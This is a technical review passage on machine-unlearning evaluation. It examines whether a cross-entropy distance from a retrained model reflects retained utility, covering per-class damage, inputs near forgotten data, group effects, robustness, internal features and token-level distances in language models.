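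On Tiny ImageNet, SCRUB and AMUN have the same distance, 1.25, although SCRUB classifies 54.5% of the retained training images correctly and AMUN 100.0%. Their accuracies on test images could be much closer. The original model classifies every retained training image correctly but only about 60% of test images, which means that much of its training accuracy comes from memorising individual images. If SCRUB removed this memorisation and little else, its training accuracy would fall to about the level of its test accuracy, while its outputs on test images would hardly change.

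Two other results fit this explanation. SCRUB's accuracy on test images after class removal was 48.9%, not far below 54.5%. A membership inference attack on its network is right 51.2% of the time, close to chance, compared with 73.0% for the retrained model and 80.5% for AMUN. Lost memory would produce this result, but the attack is also right about 50% of the time on networks that have collapsed. Test accuracy after random removal would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give it.

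Training accuracy can't separate the best methods here, while the distance can. The original model also classifies all the retained training images correctly, but at 1.72 it is further from the retrained model than Representation Unlearning, at 1.13. It is unclear what produced this improvement. Let $z$ be an image's activations, $\mu$ their average over the dataset and $\beta$ the weight of the forgetting term. After random removal, forgotten and retained images come from the same distribution, so the inserted layer that minimises the training loss is

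$$f(z) = \frac{z + \beta\mu}{1 + \beta}.$$

Almudévar and Ortega set $\beta$ to 0.001, which would move each image's activations a thousandth of the way towards the average and leave the outputs almost unchanged, so the 0.59 nats must come from something else, such as training that stopped before reaching this minimum. A layer that weakened the scores would make the network less confident, which could lower the distance without correcting any answers.

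### The noise experiment

An appendix to the paper contains a more controlled comparison, in which the method, network and data stay the same. The zero-shot version of Representation Unlearning assumes that the final layer's weights are good stand-ins for the classes. Almudévar and Ortega tested what happens when they are not by adding random noise of increasing strength $\sigma$ to those weights. The cells again give retain accuracy, forget accuracy and Test CE after class removal.

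| Noise $\sigma$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 93.2 / 6.4 / 0.42 | 70.1 / 0.6 / 1.15 | 54.6 / 1.1 / 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 91.9 / 0.1 / 0.36 | 68.4 / 0.4 / 1.08 | 52.9 / 1.7 / 1.79 |
| 0.2 | 83.5 / 0.8 / 0.68 | 64.3 / 1.0 / 1.15 | 49.3 / 3.5 / 1.90 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 / 1.4 / 1.18 | 59.4 / 1.7 / 1.50 | 44.2 / 6.0 / 2.39 |

On CIFAR-100, retain accuracy falls by 5.8 points between no noise and a noise level of 0.2, but Test CE stays at 1.15. Forgetting also hardly changes, with accuracy on the forgotten classes at 0.6% and 1.0%, or three and five of 500 test images. When retain accuracy falls another 4.9 points, Test CE rises by 0.35 nats. Tiny ImageNet follows the same pattern, with Test CE rising by 0.09 nats over the first 5.3 points of lost accuracy and by 0.49 over the next 5.1. However, its Test CE varies more between seeds, and forgetting also gets worse.

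Better forgetting could explain the dip in distance on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.1. The forgotten class makes up a tenth of the test images, and the network's accuracy on it falls from 6.4% to 0.1%. This explanation is possible but less likely on CIFAR-100. Outputs on forgotten images can move closer to the retrained model's while forget accuracy stays the same, but those images are only 5% of the test set, so it would take a fall of 1.9 nats on them to offset a rise of 0.1 nats on the retained classes. Lower confidence would also keep the distance flat as more predictions become wrong. The appendix doesn't report confidence or separate distances for the forgotten and retained classes, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

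The appendix rows without noise should match the main table, but some don't. On CIFAR-100, retain accuracy is 69.3% and Test CE is 0.97 in the main table, but they are 70.1% and 1.15 in the appendix. On Tiny ImageNet, they are 51.6% and 1.98 in the main table and 54.6% and 1.81 in the appendix. Almudévar and Ortega don't explain the differences. Since repeating the experiment shifted Test CE by 0.18 on CIFAR-100, the dip from 1.15 to 1.08 is weak evidence of a real change. The fall in accuracy without a rise in distance is better supported, because those rows all come from the same experiment and vary little between seeds.

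The results after random removal match the main table to within 0.02 nats. On CIFAR-10, the distance rises early and then levels off:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Retain accuracy (training images) | Test CE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 86.6 | 1.46 |
| 0.2 | 48.3 | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 38.3 | 2.07 |

The first 12.2 points of lost accuracy add 0.99 nats to the distance, the next 38.3 add 0.56 and the last 10.0 add only 0.05. Here the damaged network does seem to be hedging. If the retrained model is nearly certain of its answers, a distance of 2.07 means that the damaged network gives the same class a probability of about $e^{-2.07} = 0.13$ (a geometric mean over the test images), close to the 0.10 it would give by guessing evenly among ten classes. A network that guesses evenly can't score above 2.30, so further damage adds little to the distance. EMMN, which stays confident as it fails,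 classifies 15.0% of the same dataset's retained training images correctly and scores 11.50.

The distances still put the CIFAR-10 networks in the right order, since the least accurate network has the largest distance. But the last increase, from 2.02 to 2.07, is misleadingly small for a ten-point difference in accuracy.

### Whether the pattern recurs elsewhere

Few other papers compare methods on both retain accuracy and a divergence over test images that the model should still handle. Several compute the divergence on forgotten data instead. In one experiment, Newatia and colleagues compared RELOAD, the method they propose, with other methods for forgetting 100 images from a single class. Two methods that retrain only the last layers had higher retain accuracy than RELOAD, but RELOAD had the lowest divergence on the forgotten images. These results don't contradict each other, because retain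 accuracy measures utility and divergence on the forgotten images measures forgetting.

*LoTUS* (2025) reports both the Jensen–Shannon divergence on the forget set and the "average gap", which is the mean difference from the retrained model in four accuracies (forget set, retain set, test set and membership inference attack). In tests that removed one class from a ResNet-18, the two measures ranked nine unlearning methods almost independently, with a rank correlation, calculated from the published values, of 0.11 on Tiny ImageNet and −0.07 on CIFAR-100. The method SSD had the lowest divergence and the third-largest gap on Tiny ImageNet, and the second-lowest divergence and the largest gap on CIFAR-100.

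This resembles the disagreement in Almudévar and Ortega's tables, but the average gap combines forgetting and utility, and the divergence leaves out the retained classes. *LoTUS* warns that the average gap alone can mislead and recommends reporting both measures.

*Attribute-to-Delete* includes a case where choosing settings by distance on the forget set alone selected a network with near-chance accuracy. Georgiev and colleagues argue that a model with a low KLoM score, their measure of divergence between groups of models, must have high accuracy "by definition" if the retrained model does. That reasoning holds for the inputs on which they measure the score, but for their accuracy table they chose each method's settings by the lowest KLoM on the forget set. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the forgotten images, then had an accuracy of 10.92% on one of nine forget sets,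 close to guessing among ten classes. The retrained model scored 88.46%. A possible reason is that no setting of gradient ascent came close to the retrained model on the hardest forgotten images, so even its lowest KLoM was high.

Other evidence suggests that distance and accuracy often agree. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compares an accuracy-based score with top-1 disagreement, on forget sets that range from barely to highly memorised. For most algorithms, the two measures agreed on which forget sets were harder to unlearn. Disagreement with the retrained model was about 7% to 15% for highly memorised data and lower for the rest. This comparison ranks forget sets rather than methods, and top-1 disagreement ignores confidence, so it could not have detected the effect of hedging.

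Andreou and colleagues provide the closest match to Almudévar and Ortega's comparison, reporting accuracy and activation distance on the same retained test images. For a vision transformer that had to forget one celebrity's face, the six methods rank in the same order on both measures. Random Labels is best, with an accuracy of 99.98% and a distance of 0.11, and fine-tuning is worst, at 77.12% and 0.32. After random removal, Bad Teacher has the smallest distance and the accuracy nearest to the retrained model's (98.79% against 98.58%), while two methods with higher accuracy are further from the retrained model. Activation distance has an upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate it as they can a KL divergence. The agreement might therefore not hold for the cross-entropy distance.

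For their ResNet-18, ranking the methods by distance after random removal exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. SSD has the lowest accuracy, 17.73%, and the smallest distance, 0.67, while fine-tuning has the highest accuracy, 95.09%, and the largest distance, 0.98. This would be the most extreme published disagreement if the numbers were sound, but some of the class-removal distances for the same network are larger than the formula allows. If the code compared the two models' outputs on different images, that alone would produce the reversal. Confident outputs for unrelated images are usually far apart because they favour different classes, so a damaged network with less confident outputs would appear closer to the reference than a working one.

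## Damage that an average over test outputs misses

Suppose a test set has 100 equally common retained classes, and an edit adds 5 nats to the divergence on every image in one of them. The probability of a correct answer that was close to 1 falls to about 0.007, but the average distance rises by only 5/100 = 0.05 nats. When Almudévar and Ortega repeated one of their CIFAR-100 experiments, Test CE changed by 0.18, so a rise of 0.05 could easily be mistaken for noise.

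An edit that adds 0.05 nats to every class produces the same average. The rows below assume a seed-to-seed distance of 0.50 nats in each class.

| Comparison with the retrained model | Average distance | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Second retrained model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unlearned model, damage spread evenly | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Unlearned model, one class ruined | 0.55 | 5.50 |

If $\pi_c$ is the share of test inputs in class $c$ and $d_c$ is the distance on those inputs, the overall distance is $d = \sum_c \pi_c d_c$. The same saved outputs are enough to compute each $d_c$. Each class also needs its own seed-to-seed distance $s_c$. The class with the largest excess over this distance, $e_c = d_c - s_c$, is the worst affected.

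This number is noisy when the groups are small. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If the divergence varies between images with a standard deviation of 1.9 nats, as in the earlier example of two confident models, each class average has a standard error of 0.19 nats. The highest of the 100 averages would then be about 0.5 nats above the typical one even if the edit did no damage. The worst class's divergence should therefore be compared with the worst class's divergence between two retrained models. A ruined class at 5 nats would stand out, but an excess of 0.4 nats could be noise.

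A high percentile can miss damage that per-class values would show. If unlearning ruins one of 100 equally common classes, the 95th percentile that Georgiev and colleagues use would miss it, because the damage affects only 1% of the inputs. Without labels, one can group the inputs by the retrained model's most likely class, or check what the 1% with the largest divergence have in common.

Overall accuracy can hide differences between classes. In the random-removal experiment by Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues, the best method came within 0.64 points of the retrained model's overall test accuracy. Compared with the retrained model, it was 3.0 points worse on deer and 2.6 worse on trucks, but 2.2 points better on dogs and 1.5 better on cats. With 1,000 test images per class, the standard error of the deer gap is up to 1.6 points, so chance could account for much of this spread.

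The choice of reference model matters at least as much. Accuracy on cats fell by 9.4 points from the original model after unlearning and by 10.9 points after retraining, so the drop after unlearning does not show any harm beyond what retraining would have done. The paper nevertheless interprets it as a sign that unlearning disrupts features near class boundaries.

### Damage near the forgotten data

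Damage is likely to be concentrated on inputs that resemble what the network had to forget. Similar classes share features. The parts of a network that respond to wheels and windscreens help it recognise both trucks and cars, so weakening them to remove trucks can also impair its recognition of cars. Similar classes also share a decision boundary. After forgetting trucks, the network must assign the images it used to call trucks to other classes, and an edit that pushes those images across the boundary can move nearby images of cars too.

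Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, tested this by removing one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the network's internal features over images of the forgotten class to get a prototype, then ranked the retained test images by how close their features were to it. The table gives accuracy on all retained test images and on the nearest 2% (about 180 images), averaged over three runs.

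| Model | All retained | Nearest 10% | Nearest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 77.56 | 57.78 |
| Retrained | 94.71 | 84.11 | 81.11 |
| Spotter | 94.00 | 80.56 | 77.22 |
| DELETE | 94.03 | 78.78 | 74.44 |
| UNSC | 93.92 | 79.56 | 75.56 |
| Random Labels | 91.41 | 71.33 | 61.67 |
| SalUn | 89.09 | 73.22 | 63.89 |
| NegGrad | 81.37 | 54.89 | 37.78 |

DELETE trains the network to match its own earlier outputs with the forgotten class masked out. It is 0.68 points behind the retrained model overall and 6.67 points behind on the nearest 2% of images. On the nearest 10%, the gap is 5.33 points, which contributes 0.53 points to the overall gap, or nearly four fifths of it. For SalUn, which does more damage everywhere, the nearest 10% contributes about a fifth of the overall gap, so the average is most misleading for the methods that score best on it.

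Whether DELETE harmed accuracy on these images depends on whether it is compared with the original model or a retrained one. The original model classified only 57.78% of the nearest 2% correctly, presumably because it mistook many of them for the forgotten class. Removing that class eliminates the mistake, and DELETE raised accuracy to 74.44%. Users would notice the improvement, although retraining would have brought a larger one. NegGrad, a form of gradient ascent, did harm by either comparison, since its accuracy was 20 points below the original model's.

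Image difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Images near the forgotten class are hard for every model, and a small disturbance can change any prediction with a small margin, whether or not the image is near that class. Equally hard images far from the forgotten class would be a useful control, but the experiment doesn't include any.

Ha and colleagues also propose a measure of this damage, OU@ε, that needs no retained data. It starts from the forgotten images and perturbs each one slightly, usually in the direction that most increases the original model's error, so that it ends up near or just across the decision boundary. On these perturbed images $x_p$, it compares two outputs:

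$$\mathrm{OU@}\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x_p}\, D\big(\tilde p_{\text{original}}(x_p) \parallel q(x_p)\big).$$

Here $\tilde p_{\text{original}}$ is the original model's output with the forgotten classes removed and the rest rescaled, $q$ is the unlearned model's output, and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the experiments. The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is 0.03.

Among the ten unlearning methods in Ha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, a lower OU@ε usually goes with higher accuracy on the nearest 2% of images. The rank correlation, calculated from the published values, is 0.77. But the retrained model scores 0.2384, worse than eight of the ten methods, even though it has the highest accuracy on those images. OU@ε measures departure from the original model's behaviour, so the retrained model scores worse for having learned a different boundary. Ha and colleagues accept this because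 they do not use the retrained model as their standard. Someone who does can compute the cross-entropy distance from the retrained model on the same perturbed images, and compare it with the distance between two models retrained with different seeds.

Damage is not always concentrated near the forgotten data. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues built a set of retained examples that resemble forgotten ones. For each of 5,000 randomly chosen forgotten images, they took the retained training image of the same class whose internal features in the original model had the highest cosine similarity to those of the forgotten image. Removing duplicates left 4,575 images.

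They then compared two ways of choosing which part of the network to edit. Both multiply each parameter by its gradient to estimate its importance, and select the highest-scoring neurons until they cover 30% of all parameters. Both then reset those neurons and retrain them on the retain set. The baseline scores only importance to the forget set. The "difference" method subtracts importance to the retain set, which protects neurons that are important to both. The table shows how many percentage points each unlearned model is below the retrained one. Its results for the difference method are from the best version, which estimates importance to the retain set from a random sample of 5,000 images.

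| Accuracy gap | Baseline | Difference method |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 2.58 | 0.64 |
| All retained training images | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Retained images similar to forgotten ones | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The difference method did better on all three, but the similar images lost less than the retain set as a whole. The paper's explanation is that images with a close neighbour tend to lie in crowded regions, where the network can relearn them from many similar examples. Unusual images depend more on memorisation and are harder to recover. If this is right, random removal is more likely to harm atypical examples than close neighbours of the forgotten ones. Class removal would put the neighbours at risk, because no similar images of the removed class remain to keep the boundary in place.

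A gap of 0.31% is only about 14 of the 4,575 images, a gap of 0.04% is about two, and the paper reports no error bars. Training accuracy is also too coarse to show small changes. The paper computes the divergence only on the forget set.

A method can also achieve a small gap on similar images by changing the model very little. Another version in the same study, which divides one importance score by the other, left accuracy on these images within 0.02 points of the retrained model's. But accuracy on the forgotten images was still almost four points too high, so this version had not removed them properly.

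### Groups that the retrained model also serves worse

Some groups of people may request deletion more often than others. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the case where all the requests come from one group. They trained a network to estimate age on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, and then removed half the training images of African American people aged 20 to 29.

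Retraining without these images lowered test accuracy for the group from 71.2% to 58.7% and overall test accuracy from 57.2% to 56.5%. On CelebA, where the network has to recognise blond hair, retraining without half the blond men cut accuracy on that group from 40.6% to 34.4% and left overall accuracy at 95.9%. Blond men make up 0.8% of the CelebA training images. If they are as rare in the test set, a 6.2-point drop on them lowers overall accuracy by 0.05 points.

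Measuring accuracy separately for each group reveals these losses, but measuring the distance for each group does not, because the retrained model used as the reference has lost the accuracy too. An unlearned model that is just as inaccurate on the group would be close to the retrained model, and one that kept the original model's accuracy would be further away. On FairFace, SalUn ended with 60.3% accuracy on the affected group, and L1-sparse, which fine-tunes the network while shrinking its weights, ended with 69.4%. SalUn's accuracy is closer to the retrained model's 58.7%. De Min and colleagues did not report a divergence from the retrained model, but a distance computed on this group's images could well also place SalUn closer.

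Forgetting some of a group's images does not force accuracy on that group to fall. L1-sparse alone does not show this, because its higher accuracy may come from incomplete forgetting. It still classifies 74.1% of the forgotten images correctly, against 57.8% for the retrained model. But De Min and colleagues also retrained with a correction for the group's smaller size. If a group had $\nu_{\text{before}}$ training images and keeps $\nu_{\text{after}}$, they sample each remaining image $\nu_{\text{before}}/\nu_{\text{after}}$ times as often, so that the group appears in training as frequently as before. This model never saw the forgotten images, and it reached 69.6% accuracy on the affected group in FairFace and 41.3% in CelebA. On Waterbirds, a much smaller dataset, the correction recovered only 2.2 of the 7.2 lost points, perhaps because the network overfitted the few images left.

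De Min and colleagues measure all their methods against the corrected model, which is the better reference when the operator has promised to keep serving every group equally well. Otherwise, a report of the distance also needs to compare each group's accuracy with the original model's.

Removing an entire group raises a different problem, because the model must still assign its members to some other group. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that when CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was made to forget "Young Female", predictions moved to "Old Female" at all three model sizes tested. Accuracy on photographs of older women would not reveal this change, because the new errors are on photographs of younger women. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* that averages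 can also understate how much information a model retains about small groups, although this concerns forgetting rather than utility.

### Inputs outside the test set

An unlearned model can have a distance of zero from the retrained model on every test image and still behave differently on other images. For example, suppose a two-class classifier's score for the first class is $4x_1 + v x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every test image. The retrained model has $v = 0$ and the unlearned model has $v = 40$. On a test image with $x_1 = 1$, both give the first class a probability of 0.982, so the distance between them is zero. If a change of camera shifts $x_2$ to −0.2, the retrained model's output stays the same, but the unlearned model's probability falls to 0.018, and the divergence on that image is 3.86 nats.

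*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result of this kind. It constructs a data distribution for which two networks can be arbitrarily close in both weights and test error, yet one withstands small adversarial changes to its inputs and the other fails on almost all of them. The two networks also differ as much as possible in fairness, defined as the gap in accuracy between groups. The proof uses linear networks and data chosen for the purpose, so it shows that such pairs exist, but not that unlearning tends to produce them. It also concerns test error rather than divergence between outputs, although the example above shows that zero divergence doesn't rule out such damage either.

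Very few studies have measured how unlearning affects robustness. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial images after unlearning. Networks that had undergone "grokking", a late improvement in generalisation after a network already fits its training data, remained more robust than networks taken from before that point. Because this compares two kinds of starting model, it provides little evidence about how much robustness is lost by unlearning instead of retraining. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) tests forgetting by using 100 perturbed copies of each forgotten image to measure how much information about it the network retains. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) includes tests with corrupted CIFAR images, some of them corrupted during unlearning.

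The distance on uncorrupted test images is weak evidence of robustness. Anyone who already has the two models can test robustness with little extra compute by adding blur, noise or brightness changes to the retained test images, running both models on the same corrupted copies, and computing the distance again. The distance between models retrained with different seeds also needs to be measured on these copies.

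### Internal features

Developers often reuse a trained network for a new task by keeping its encoder, the layers that turn an image into a list of features, and replacing the final layer. The distance covers only outputs for the old classes, which can stay the same while the features change. A ResNet-18 describes each image with 512 features. With ten classes, the final layer produces ten scores, and the softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the probabilities depend on at most nine directions in the 512-dimensional feature space. An extra encoder layer that erased the other 503 directions would leave every probability, and therefore the distance, unchanged, but it would make the network worse at any new task that relied on them.

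Studies of internal features mix the question of whether a method has forgotten with the question of whether the model has kept its utility. The method has failed to forget if the features still contain information about the forgotten data, and the model has lost utility if they have become less useful for new tasks. These questions need separate answers because the same result can be good for one and bad for the other.

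Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, unlearned 100 randomly chosen classes out of 1,000 from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They tested the encoder on three other datasets: Office-Home (everyday objects), CUB (bird species) and DomainNet-126 (objects in several visual styles). They classified each image by the labels of the images with the most similar features, which requires no further training. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

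| Model | Retained ImageNet classes (test) | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| Retrained | 75.6 | 77.3 | 36.9 | 82.0 |
| Pseudo Labeling | 76.9 | 80.3 | 43.3 | 84.0 |
| SCAR | 77.4 | 78.0 | 42.8 | 83.1 |
| DUCK | 74.5 | 79.8 | 39.0 | 82.5 |
| Contrastive Unlearning | 73.3 | 75.8 | 33.9 | 80.1 |
| SCRUB | 65.7 | 74.7 | 42.2 | 80.9 |
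| SalUn | 19.1 | 38.5 | 8.0 | 42.5 |
| Random Labels | 13.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.3 | 29.7 | 10.4 | 42.2 |

Pseudo Labeling uses no retained images and has some of the best output scores. Its accuracy on the forgotten classes is 1.0%, and its features are as good for new tasks as the original model's. Such features are excellent for utility, but Kim and colleagues count them as a shortcoming because the retrained model does less well on the new tasks. The extra accuracy suggests that knowledge from the forgotten classes remains in the encoder.

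None of the models in the results has sound outputs but badly damaged features. SalUn, Random Labels and gradient ascent lost 26 to 48 points on new tasks, but their accuracy on the retained classes also collapsed, so the damage is visible without testing the features. Contrastive Unlearning comes closest to hidden damage. It is 1.5 to 3.0 points below the retrained model on the new tasks, but it is also 2.3 points below on the retained classes. SCRUB is closer to the opposite case. It lost 9.9 points on the retained classes, yet on the new tasks it ranges from 2.6 points below the retrained model to 5.3 above it, so much of its damage is probably in the final layer.

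Kim and colleagues also compared the models' features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two networks treat the same images as similar. By this measure, every unlearned model was closer to the original than to the retrained one. That alone is weak evidence of leftover information, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights while the retrained one starts from scratch. Even the original and retrained models have a CKA of about 88% on ImageNet, and the published table has no second retrained model to show how much of the 12-point shortfall comes from the random seed.

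In a harder version of the test, Kim and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the new task, rather than random ones, so that a retrained encoder would have no close substitutes to learn from. As they increased the number of forgotten classes from 100 to 300, Pseudo Labeling's output scores stayed high, but its features moved further and further from the retrained model's.

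*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of leftover information. It introduces a method that freezes the encoder, so it cannot remove anything from it, and trains only the final layer to match the original model's output with the forgotten class masked out. On CIFAR-10, this took 6.2 seconds, while each of the five established methods in the comparison took at least 28 times as long. Test accuracy was 0.42 points from the retrained model's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the retrained model was 0.519, the second lowest of the six methods, and the lowest was 0.469.

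They then replaced the final layers of several unlearned networks with new ones and trained only the new layers on 2% of the full training data, including some images of the forgotten class. Accuracy on the forgotten class reached at most 41% with the retrained model's encoder, but exceeded 82% with encoders from Bad Teacher, SalUn and Random Labels.

To put a number on what remains, Jeon and colleagues estimate the mutual information $I$ between each layer's features and a label that marks whether an image belongs to the forget set. Their index compares the unlearned model with the other two:

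$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big(I_\ell^{\text{unlearned}} - I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(I_\ell^{\text{original}} - I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\big)}.$$

This score is 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original. The method with the frozen encoder scores exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB scores −0.056 and SalUn scores 0.936, even though SalUn's test accuracy is within 0.22 points of the retrained model's.

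These findings show a failure to forget, but they do not show a loss of utility. The frozen encoder, for example, is as useful for any new task as it was before unlearning. Someone who uses the distance only to measure utility can accept these findings without changing the result, but a small distance does not justify claiming that the data is gone.

Recovering a class from an encoder does not prove that the encoder was trained on it. Ha and colleagues rebuilt the final layer's weights for a forgotten CIFAR-10 class from the features of just five images. This restored accuracy on the forgotten training images to 83.84% for DELETE and to 58.70% for the retrained model, which had never seen the class. General features learned from other animals and vehicles are often enough to recognize a new class. The difference between the two accuracies is therefore the measure of leftover information.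 On a face-recognition dataset, the retrained model scored higher, with 78.90% compared with 25.47% for DELETE.

### Accuracy has the same limits

A defender of the distance can reply that most of these objections apply to any measure computed on a finite test set. If one of 100 classes falls from 75% accuracy to zero, overall accuracy falls by 0.75 percentage points, which is as easy to overlook as 0.05 nats. Test accuracy also misses damage to performance on blurred images and to unused features. Goel and colleagues' theorem is itself about test error.

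The reply is largely right, and the distance makes the problem easier to fix. It needs no labels, so one can compute it on whichever inputs matter. An operator worried about a new camera can take a few thousand photographs with it and run the unlearned and retrained models on them. For a new task, one can train the same kind of final layer on each encoder with the same data and measure the distance between the resulting classifiers. This would expose differences in features that the old outputs never used.

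Results on chosen inputs can mislead. A subset of 180 images gives a standard error of about 0.14 nats if the divergence varies as much as in the earlier example, and searching through many subsets will eventually find one that looks bad by chance. It is safer to name the groups before running the test: the classes most similar to the forgotten one, any group that made many of the deletion requests, and the conditions in which people will use the model.

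The losses that De Min and colleagues found are the exception, because measuring the distance on different inputs does not reveal them. When the retrained model has become worse at recognising a group, a small distance on that group's images means that the unlearned model has become worse too.

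## Applying the measure to language models

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it generates a token of its answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 entries in the Llama 3 models. The cross-entropy distance applies to each of these predictions as it does to an image classifier's output. But one answer can contain hundreds of predictions, and averaging the distance over all of them can hide a wrong answer among many easily predicted words.

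### The distance per token

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of an answer. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to every possible token at position $t$, after reading the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the answer. The distance for this answer is

$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_t \parallel q_t).$$

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with the original model in place of the retrained one, to check whether an edit changed answers to forgotten questions more than answers to retained ones.

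Both models read the same text up to each position, rather than text they generated themselves. They also need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that their predictions can be compared token by token.

Saving the retrained model's outputs is less practical than with images. In 32-bit precision, the probabilities for one position take about half a megabyte, so a million positions would take half a terabyte. Running the two models side by side avoids this storage. Alternatively, one can save only the probabilities of the retrained model's 100 most likely tokens at each position and merge the rest into one class. Merging cannot increase a KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full divergence.

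Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The answer has seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. At the sixth token, the retrained model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.20, while the unlearned model gives them 0.30 and 0.70, so the divergence is 0.534 nats. For each of the other six tokens, the retrained model gives the token in the answer a probability of 0.99 and the unlearned model gives it 0.98. Both models put the remainder on the same single alternative, so each of these tokens contributes 0.003 nats.

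The average over the seven tokens is 0.079 nats. If the same fact appears in a 50-token answer whose other 49 tokens are easy, the average falls to 0.014, although the unlearned model still assigns the wrong city a higher probability than the right one. The last row below describes an unlearned model that matches the retrained one on "Canberra" but assigns every easy token a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.99.

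| Unlearned model | Tokens | Average per token | Sum over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers "Sydney", short answer | 7 | 0.079 | 0.55 |
| Prefers "Sydney", long answer | 50 | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| Prefers "Canberra", less confident on easy tokens | 50 | 0.024 | 1.21 |

Of the two models with long answers, the one with the right answer has the larger distance, whether the distance is averaged or summed over tokens. Summing prevents answer length from changing how much the one important token counts, but many small changes in confidence still affect the total.

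Real text also contains many tokens that are easy to predict. In step-by-step reasoning written by a language model, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. These papers measure the entropy of one model's predictions, not the difference between two models. But if two models both give the same token a probability close to 1, their predictions can't differ much at that position, so most positions in such text will usually add little to the distance.

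*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often decide which way the reasoning goes, so it makes sense to report a second average over the 20% of positions where the retrained model has the highest entropy. Choosing positions by the retrained model's entropy keeps them the same for every unlearning method. A high percentile of the token divergences can reveal problems at low-entropy positions, where the retrained model gives one token a high probability and the unlearned model does not.

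### Differences that compound

When two models write their own answers, an early difference between them changes the text on which every later token depends. Suppose both models choose the most likely token at every step, with a 1% chance of choosing differently at each position. The chance that they write the same 200 tokens is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. A distance computed on a fixed text does not capture this effect, because both models are given the same preceding text at every position.

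The divergence between whole answers does include it. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions over complete answers, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \parallel q_t).$$

This equation holds only if the retrained model generates the answers. On text from another source, such as a test set written by people, the sum measures how the models continue that text, not how their own answers differ.

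At 0.02 nats per token, the divergence over a 200-token answer is 4 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives no information from 2 nats upward, so a small per-token distance can guarantee nothing about the full answer. The answers may still be equally good, because two models can word the same answer differently. Finding out requires comparing the answers themselves, for example by checking whether their final results are correct.

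Measuring the distance only on text from the retrained model can also miss some failures. If the unlearned model tends to get stuck repeating a phrase, the retrained model may never generate the text that triggers the repetition. Also computing the distance on the unlearned model's answers covers those cases.

### Retraining only the fine-tuning stage

Nobody pretrains a large language model again for each deletion request. As *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out, evaluators therefore typically have no retrained model, so they use substitutes.

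The most common way to get a reference model is to repeat only the last part of training. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all 200 authors to get the original model, and fine-tune the same pretrained model on, for example, 180 of them to get the reference. Because the authors don't exist, pretraining can't have taught the model about them, so the reference has never seen the facts about the other 20. *FAME* (2025) does the same with fictional actors, in several languages, and calls its reference the "Gold" model.

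A reference of this kind takes little enough compute that researchers can train several and measure the seed-to-seed distance. Comparing an edited model with the reference can show how the edit changed what the model learned in fine-tuning, but not how the model would behave if the data had been missing from pretraining. If a real author's books were in the pretraining data, both the original model and the reference were trained on them.

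The retain-only model can also answer questions about the forgotten data. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that TOFU's retain-only model included the target facts in its answers to a considerable share of the forgotten questions, possibly because the retained questions are so similar. This matters more for measuring forgetting than for measuring utility.

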